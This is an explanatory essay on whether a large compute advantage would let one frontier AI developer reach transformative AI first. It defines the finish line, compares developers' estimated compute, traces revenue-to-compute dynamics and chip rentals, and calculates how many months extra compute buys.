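# Does a large compute advantage make one AI developer likely to reach transformative AI first?

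## What would it mean for one developer to reach transformative AI first?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has done this yet, but several companies are trying to build one that will, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. They are called frontier developers because they train models at or near the best available level. They differ in how much computing power they can use and how threatened they feel by AI, and either difference might help predict which of them will reach transformative AI first. Whether it does depends partly on evidence and partly on what "transformative", "first" and "likely" mean.

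### The finish line

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2016 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version lists three ways AI could qualify. AI systems could be able to do, without human help, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. They could be able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive such a transition.

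Transformative AI is a very high bar, and readers repeatedly underestimated it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. Writers still use "transformative AI" loosely, and according to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some apply it to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. The difference matters for a race because one developer could bring about an electricity-sized change and another, years later, one as large as the industrial revolution.

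Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do, whereas transformative AI describes, at least in the rough definition, what happens to the world. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Caporal quotes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Transformative AI is mostly the looser term because, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, a system that could read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it failed at many other things people do.

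The rough definition is based on effects, which arrive after the system does, so people might agree on which developer was first only years later. The detailed definition is mostly about what systems can do, so an observer could in principle name a date much sooner.

### Why "first" is blurred

The arguments over AGI in 2026 suggest how an announcement of transformative AI would go. On September 3, OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), one journalist asked whether this was a formal announcement, and Brockman answered that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept. Caporal notes that three days later Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

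Researchers disagree about whether any developer has already reached AGI. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser talked to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language models, and to Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models do. A developer reached AGI some time ago if Agüera y Arcas is right, but none has if Bach is. Agreeing on a single standard helps, but it can be one that no system meets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems in a 2025 evaluation failed the well-educated-adult test because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and the systems had gaps, notably in long-term memory.

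Which developer is ahead can also depend on the standard used. Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 of them into one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, works out the relative difficulty of the tests from models that took several of them, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones. In Epoch AI's data, a small version of GPT-5 with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and another version, about three points higher, solved 19%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI of any model, at 166. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering, which matters a good deal for building AI.

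Outsiders see the order in which companies release models, which may differ from the order in which they build them. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reported that in November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. If one developer finished a model in January and released it in June, while a rival finished in March and released in April, the public would think the rival got there first.

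Near-ties are common too. *AI #194*, part of Mowshowitz's (2026) weekly survey of AI news, listed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 among the stories of the week to November 12. A week later, *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the ECI. Anthropic reached that level first, but its lead was so small that any benefit from it is hard to identify.

### Compute, methods and time

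Compute is the computing power a developer can use. Because chips differ in speed, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, at the same time. The compute a developer uses can differ from the compute it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud providers, while Google owns an enormous fleet of chips and gives DeepMind only part of it.

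Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments include trying out ideas at various scales, generating training data and training models that are never released. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Inference means running finished models, largely to serve customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

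Comparing developers' total compute can therefore mislead. If a developer with two million H100-equivalents uses three quarters of them to serve customers, and a rival with one million uses half, the first has twice the compute, but each has 500,000 left for research. The size of the final training run can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI's final run was smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 in total, including experiments.

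Algorithmic progress can substitute for chips because better algorithms or data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. A later Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of about a tenfold reduction a year, but its 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

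Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer has 100,000 chips and its methods are four times as efficient as a rival's, the rival would need 400,000 chips to match its effective compute. This is a simplification, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. The Epoch AI essay cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Where that pattern holds, a developer with more chips gains more efficiency from the same method.

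A developer's lead time is the number of months until the next developer reaches the same capability. Leads over the field as a whole have been short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software without needing more chips. This happens, roughly,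 if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, because each round of improvement then leads to a bigger one. Below that threshold the process dies out, and the estimates that Epoch AI reviews fall on both sides of it.

If takeoff lasts ten years, a developer with a three-month lead is barely ahead throughout. If takeoff lasts six months, the same lead puts that developer halfway through before the second one starts. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that leading AI figures claimed machines had begun to speed up their own development. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, rejected the idea.

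### Resources or pressure

One hypothesis is that the developer with the most resources will get there first. In *I know when the Singularity will occur*, a post on the forum LessWrong, PhilGoetz (2013) declared that Google had already won the race. He argued that it had the most computing capacity, the best collection of people able to work on AI, the largest stores of data and almost certainly the biggest relevant research budget. He also pointed out that large investments had produced the first flight to the moon and the first sequence of the human genome. Nobody invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and sequenced the genome alone, though he thought a very clever person could have.

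A commenter objected that Microsoft and IBM had also once looked like winners. PhilGoetz replied that neither had ever behaved as though its goal was to build AI. This is a reasonable reply, but it implies that resources matter only if a company uses them to pursue that goal. His bet on Google has had mixed support since then. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, still named computing infrastructure, custom chips and money among Google's strengths. But three months earlier, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) had described Google as playing catch-up with OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed when PhilGoetz wrote.

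The rival hypothesis is that the developer that feels most threatened by AI will reach transformative AI first. A frightened company might put a larger share of its resources into AI, move faster and accept more risk, and so beat a richer company that feels safe. But "threat" can refer to two different worries.

The first is a threat to the company's own business. If people take their questions to a rival's chatbot, a search engine loses visitors and advertising revenue. The second is fear of what AI would do in the hands of a careless competitor or a hostile state. Mowshowitz expressed this kind of fear in *AI #197* in December 2026, after advances that led the US government and large technology companies to urge a rapid change of encryption methods. He wrote that some new capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if the American firms that keep their models closed did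 not have a large lead.

These worries can lead to different behaviour. A company that fears for its revenue does not have to be first, because it can license a rival's model or compete on how well AI fits into its other products. Licensing does not help someone who fears the rival having the technology at all. They have to either get ahead or find a way to restrain everybody, and restraining everybody means going slower themselves. A developer that feels strongly threatened will therefore not necessarily move faster.

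The two hypotheses are also hard to tell apart because Google fits both. It has a great deal of compute and a business that AI could damage, so a Google victory would be evidence for either. They are easier to tell apart when a company with more compute and a secure business competes with one that has less compute and a business under threat.

### What "likely" means

PhilGoetz did not believe the headline of his own post. In a note added later, he made the weaker claim that Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate. A commenter compared this to a lottery with a thousand tickets, in which one person holds ten and everyone else holds one each. The person with ten is ten times as likely to win as anyone else, but will still lose 99 times in 100. The commenter then asked for an actual probability that Google would win, and PhilGoetz told readers to come up with their own.

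"Likely to be first" can mean that a developer has a higher probability of being first than any single rival, or that its probability is above 50%. People often treat evidence for the first, weaker claim as evidence for the second. The two claims are closer when there are few competitors, as at the frontier of AI, but they still differ. If there are five developers and one is twice as likely to win as each of the others, its chance is two in six, or 33%. To pass 50%, it would have to be more than four times as likely as each of them, and the ratio would have to be higher still if some probability were reserved for a developer not yet on the list.

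Twice the compute doesn't necessarily mean twice the chance of reaching transformative AI first. In a lottery, each extra ticket adds the same chance of winning, but in a foot race, a runner who is slightly but reliably faster wins almost every time. AI development could resemble either, depending on how the lead time from extra compute compares with the effect of luck in research. If extra chips bring the leader's date forward by three months, but a wrong turn in research can delay any developer by a year, the compute leader is a weak favourite. If luck shifts the dates by only a week or two, the same three-month lead makes it almost certain to win.

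## Does any developer have a large compute advantage, and could one gain it?

At the end of 2025, no frontier developer had a large compute advantage over its closest rival. OpenAI probably used the most compute, but only about 1.1 times as much as Google DeepMind, and the estimates are rough, so DeepMind could have been ahead. Among the five leading American developers, the one using the most compute used a little under 3 times as much as the one using the least. Google has a much larger lead in the number of chips it owns, but DeepMind uses only about a third of them.

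### Owning chips and using them

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Nearly 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are often called hyperscalers because they run the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

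Hyperscalers rent many of their chips to cloud customers. They use others for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and for their own AI labs. Epoch AI can't tell which of these uses is largest. Meta had no cloud business in early 2026, but its recommender systems support over $200 billion a year in advertising, so it has good reason not to give every chip to its AI lab.

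Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's running chips was 46%, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Only about 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 million, were running, because chips can take weeks or months to install after delivery. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's share of that half was 35%, since business customers use its Gemini models through the cloud, and that its share of the other half was 57%. The estimate depends heavily on these two guesses, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

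### Who used the most compute

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute five developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column is calculated from the medians.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.1x |
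| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.5x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.8x |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.8x |

The top two, OpenAI and DeepMind, are too close to rank with confidence. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind. At the extremes of the intervals, OpenAI could have used half as much as DeepMind or twice as much. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in total.

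The quality of each estimate depends on what the company has disclosed, and OpenAI has disclosed the most. It reported that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing speed, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the power-based estimate.

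The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, and OpenAI had an obvious motive to make a competitor look small. Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, which suggests a bigger gap, although Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added many of them late in the year. But one campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

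The estimate for Meta has the same weakness as the one for DeepMind. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps three quarters were running. Epoch AI assigns about half of the running chips to Meta's lab, on evidence it admits is thin. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which SpaceX has described in some detail. The documentation gives SpaceXAI a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's, which would reduce OpenAI's advantage over it from 2.8x to 2.7x.

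Measuring compute in H100-equivalents adds some error. The unit compares chips by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, but Epoch AI points out that they also differ in memory and software stability. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and DeepMind mostly uses TPUs, so a 10% difference in their measured compute could easily come from the unit.

The gap between American and Chinese developers is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's AI compute owned by all Chinese companies had been falling and was just over 5% at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, well below what OpenAI alone used. If one Chinese developer had a quarter of that total, OpenAI's advantage over it would have been about 7x.

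The Chinese figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that smugglers brought in despite American export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Closing most of the gap with the hyperscalers would take millions of chips.

### Compute left for research

The leading developers seem even closer in research compute than in total compute. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, about 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development. That share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI had fewer customers to serve.

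DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on expenses it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, but it has to rent chips from cloud companies that make a profit on them. Google uses its own chips, which probably cost it less than half as much for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used roughly a million H100-equivalents for research, though it calls the evidence weak.

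Anthropic's split became clearer in October 2026, when it published its IPO prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers and at least 66% went to training, research and running Claude inside the company. If Anthropic had already been using its chips that way in December 2025, it would have had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for research, and OpenAI's advantage would shrink from 1.5x to about 1.1x. But the research share could have been as low as 52% in the first half of 2025, and at that share the advantage would have stayed at about 1.5x.

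A developer can also change how it splits its compute between research and serving customers. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for all its work, and OpenAI could nearly double its research compute by turning customers away. OpenAI would lose the revenue, but a developer that believed it was a few months from transformative AI might accept that. OpenAI couldn't move to research the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, because OpenAI doesn't control them.

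### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so figures from that date are a poor guide to who leads now. The ratios between developers also change. By Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024, DeepMind was slightly ahead of OpenAI, which had 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic and 1.9 times as much as SpaceXAI. A year later, OpenAI had 1.5 times as much as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI.

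The public figures for 2026 are mostly in gigawatts, and some are much firmer than others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* relied on two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* collected statements from SpaceX and its head, Elon Musk. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its commitment for 2030 comes from Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*.

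| Company | Capacity | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | End of 2025 | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | End of 2025 | Estimated by OpenAI |
| SpaceX | 1.7 GW | 30 September 2026 | Disclosed by SpaceX; includes chips it rents to others |
| Anthropic | Over 3.5 GW | 2026 | Expected, from unnamed sources |
| SpaceX | 2.5–3 GW | End of 2026 | Company target |
| Anthropic | About 7 GW | 2027 | Aim, from the same sources |
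| OpenAI | "Low double-digit" GW | 2027 | Internal forecast |
| SpaceX | At least 13 GW | End of 2027 | Musk's expectation |
| OpenAI | 12 GW | 2030 | Commitment, announced by Nvidia |

These numbers don't show any developer gaining a large lead. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. In May, some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. If that was right, the two companies are now roughly level. If OpenAI has 5.5 GW and Anthropic has only the 3.5 GW in the later report, OpenAI's advantage is about 1.6x, slightly more than the 1.4x it had in gigawatts a year earlier. Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their capacity goes to their AI labs.

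Most of the capacity in compute contracts doesn't exist yet, though newspapers often report the contracts as if they were compute. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up the deals Anthropic had signed by September 2026, and ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) relayed the total, 14.8 GW. Anthropic expected to have 3.5 GW in 2026, less than a quarter of that total, and the rest will arrive over several years.

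OpenAI's deals need the same care. In August 2026, it leased a campus with a planned capacity five times what it had used at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). By contrast, its November contract with the cloud company TensorWave covers 457 megawatts over six years, about a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

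### From revenue to compute

A developer that rents its chips can gain compute quickly if customers or investors provide the money. This creates a loop in which a better model attracts customers, the developer uses their payments to rent more chips, and it uses some of those chips to build the next model.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software.

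Anthropic's revenue grew enough during this period to cover its research compute. In the first half of 2025, it earned $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers. That left $140 million towards at least $1.2 billion of compute for research and internal use, so investors had to cover the rest. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. After marketing and partner fees, it had about $10.8 billion left, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, well above the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on compute for research and internal use. It still made a small operating loss because of other costs, such as salaries.

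Anthropic used its new income, and the prospect of more, to sign very large contracts. The main ones with Amazon, Google and SpaceX are below, along with a lease of Google's TPUs from the chip company Broadcom.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and later | Only if a party defaults |
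| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |

Turning revenue into more compute takes time. Anthropic links its high revenue per dollar of compute in 2026 to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, before it knew how much demand there would be. A developer that wants chips sooner can rent them for short periods, usually at a higher price. So a successful model released in January might not pay for a much larger supply of research compute until the following year, when a rival may have a successful model too.

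Investors can speed this up by providing money before the revenue arrives. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Alphabet, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. All six make chips or sell computing power, so some of their money will probably come back to them as payment for compute.

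The loop can also run backwards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has to keep paying for its compute, but its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October, and that revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore still needs to grow or raise more money.

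Anthropic isn't in danger of running out of cash soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and only $69.8 billion of its roughly $895 billion in commitments falls due within 12 months. But if customers left for a rival's clearly better coding model, Anthropic would owe the same amount with less income to pay it. It would probably have to cut research, because nobody outside the company pays for it.

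This makes it harder to tell whether compute causes a lead or follows from one. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute. Its coding tool, Claude Code, was already so popular that executives were running short of computing power, according to The Indian Express, and most of the big contracts came afterwards. Someone looking only at 2027 might see a successful developer with a huge supply of chips and conclude that the chips caused the success. To test whether compute helps, one has to compare the quality of models with the compute their developers had beforehand.

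Developers still need a lot of compute to compete. Anthropic needed something like a million H100-equivalents to get as far as it did, and it warns in its prospectus that staying at the frontier is "substantially dependent" on securing more. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, but Anthropic's $895 billion commitment to compute suggests that it does consider compute important.

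### Why chip owners rent to their rivals

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power and resell Claude to their own customers, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explained. All three also develop AI models and could refuse to rent to Anthropic, which competes with Google's DeepMind.

One reason is that Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic. At the price of the November share sale, each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses that customer's payments but recovers some of the money through the rent Anthropic pays and through its Anthropic shares. Amazon also gains a large buyer for Trainium, the AI chip it designs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic may have used more than half of Amazon's second-generation Trainium chips at the end of 2025.

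Refusing to rent chips to a rival would also do little good unless other owners refused too. If Google refused Anthropic but Microsoft didn't, Google would lose the rent and Anthropic would get its chips from Microsoft. This argument is weaker when chips are scarce, because Anthropic might then find no others to rent. But scarcity also raises the rent Google would give up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year.

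SpaceX has gone furthest in renting chips to a rival. In its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for chips in both Colossus data centres, including all of Colossus 1. According to WIRED, SpaceX called this a "dual monetization strategy", using some chips for its own models and renting out others. By November the two companies had expanded the arrangement to about $3.1 billion a month once delivery is complete. In the third quarter, 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue came from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

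SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, for $920 million a month. Google had the most AI compute in the world but still agreed to pay a competitor for more, so it evidently didn't have a large reserve of idle chips that DeepMind could have used.

### Could one developer pull away?

A chip owner could try to gain an advantage by using all its chips for its own AI development. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If it had given them all to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had about twice as much compute as OpenAI, but Google would have had to break contracts with its cloud customers and switch off the systems behind its advertising business. If it had kept serving its cloud customers and given DeepMind everything else, it would still have had to switch off the advertising systems, and DeepMind would have had about 2.3 million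 H100-equivalents, a modest advantage at 1.3 times as much as OpenAI.

SpaceX will find it easier to take its chips back, because from early 2027 either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended them, it would lose about a third of its revenue, and Anthropic would lose part of the compute it uses to compete with SpaceXAI. Even with all its chips back, SpaceX would have 2.5 to 3 GW if it met its target for the end of 2026. That is less than the 3.5 GW Anthropic expected to have, though some of Anthropic's total is presumably SpaceX's. The possibility of SpaceX ending the agreements therefore matters more to Anthropic's plans than to SpaceXAI's chance of having the most compute. But Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX, although the companies haven't announced a contract for it.

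A developer could also gain a large advantage by increasing its compute faster than its rivals for long enough. If two developers start level and one quadruples its compute every year while the other triples it, the faster one has a 2x advantage after about two years and five months. A 10x advantage would take eight years. The slower developer would therefore have years to respond.

Epoch AI applied the same growth rates to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that rent the most compute. It assumed that together they have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, as OpenAI did up to 2025, while the world total triples every year. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 63% after four. It passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year.

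This illustrates what would happen if two growth rates continued, and Epoch AI calls it naive. Even if it came true, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would necessarily have an advantage over the other. Each could have 40%, and the important gap would be between them and everyone else.

This prediction probably won't come true in full, because other companies want to use their own chips. Google uses about half of its compute, or around 12% of the world's total, outside its cloud business. Meta owned about 10% of the total and Chinese companies about 5%. If they all kept those shares, OpenAI and Anthropic could rent at most about 73% of the world's compute, leaving nothing for SpaceXAI, smaller developers or any other cloud customer.

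Money is a tighter limit. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if the world's total quadrupled too. Even though chips get cheaper for the same performance, Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. In 2026 that spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had already started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

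Without that, the leaders' growth would slow to roughly the pace at which the industry can make chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then, since companies could still add chips each year and train better models with the ones they had. But it would be harder for one developer to keep growing faster than the others.

A large compute advantage would be expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that building and running a gigawatt of capacity for five years costs about $70 billion, according to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026). If two developers had 12 GW each, doubling one's capacity would cost about $840 billion, nearly as much as all of Anthropic's commitments through 2045. Altman hopes that robots will eventually build data centres and bring the cost down, and he called $20 billion a gigawatt much more attractive.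 At that price the extra 12 GW would cost $240 billion, but the rival could buy at the same price unless OpenAI kept the robots to itself.

A developer with enough money might still be unable to get the chips or electricity. Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said in September that there was a "huge shortage" of power and labour. In November, CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report, which Reuters couldn't confirm, that Anthropic had bought 1.7 GW of gas generators. Altman has also said that makers of memory and other parts are reluctant to expand because they lost a great deal of money when they built too many factories in the past.

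Shortages make it hard to buy a compute lead at short notice and favour developers that signed contracts early. Fakti.bg reported that the memory maker Micron had already contracted over 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year, and that Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, had filled nearly all its capacity for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed large deals by then. A developer that decides in 2027 to get twice as much compute as either of them will find much of that year's output already sold.

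## How much time does extra compute buy?

At recent rates of growth, twice as much compute as a rival gives a developer a lead of about three months. OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 gave it a lead of a little under two months, and even a 10x advantage would give a lead of less than a year. The leads are short because rivals add chips quickly and everyone's methods keep improving, so a developer that is behind soon reaches the leader's current level.

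### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose every developer's compute grows by a factor g each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026, so g = 4 is a reasonable starting point. Suppose also that all developers use the same methods, and that these improve by a factor a = 3 each year, meaning that the same capability takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. Each developer's effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, or about 23% a month.

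Now suppose one developer has k times as much compute as its rival. The rival reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown by a factor of k. After t years it has grown by (g × a) multiplied by itself t times, so the lead is the value of t at which (g × a)^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

lead in years = ln(k) / ln(g × a)

The fraction divides the growth the rival needs by its growth per year. For a 2x advantage, the lead is 0.69 / 2.48 = 0.28 years, or 3.3 months. The monthly growth rate gives the same answer without logarithms. A rival that starts at 1 and grows by 23% a month reaches 1.23 after one month, 1.51 after two and 1.86 after three, and passes 2 during the fourth month.

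The table shows the lead in months for four compute ratios, assuming compute grows fourfold a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI.

| Yearly improvement in methods | 1.46x | 2x | 2.8x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 19.9 |
| 3x | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 11.1 |
| 10x | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 60x | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

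In the first row, the rival can catch up only by adding chips. Improvements in methods shorten the lead because the rival reaches the leader's current level later, using better methods than the leader had.

Each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same amount of time, so going from 5x to 10x gains no more than going from 1x to 2x, though it costs much more. For a developer with 12 GW, the first doubling would cost $840 billion and give a lead of only 3.3 months.

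A compute advantage puts a developer further ahead when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in developers' compute slowed to that rate, a 2x advantage would put a developer 4.1 months ahead. If nobody could add chips, the lead would be 7.6 months, because the rival could catch up only through better methods.

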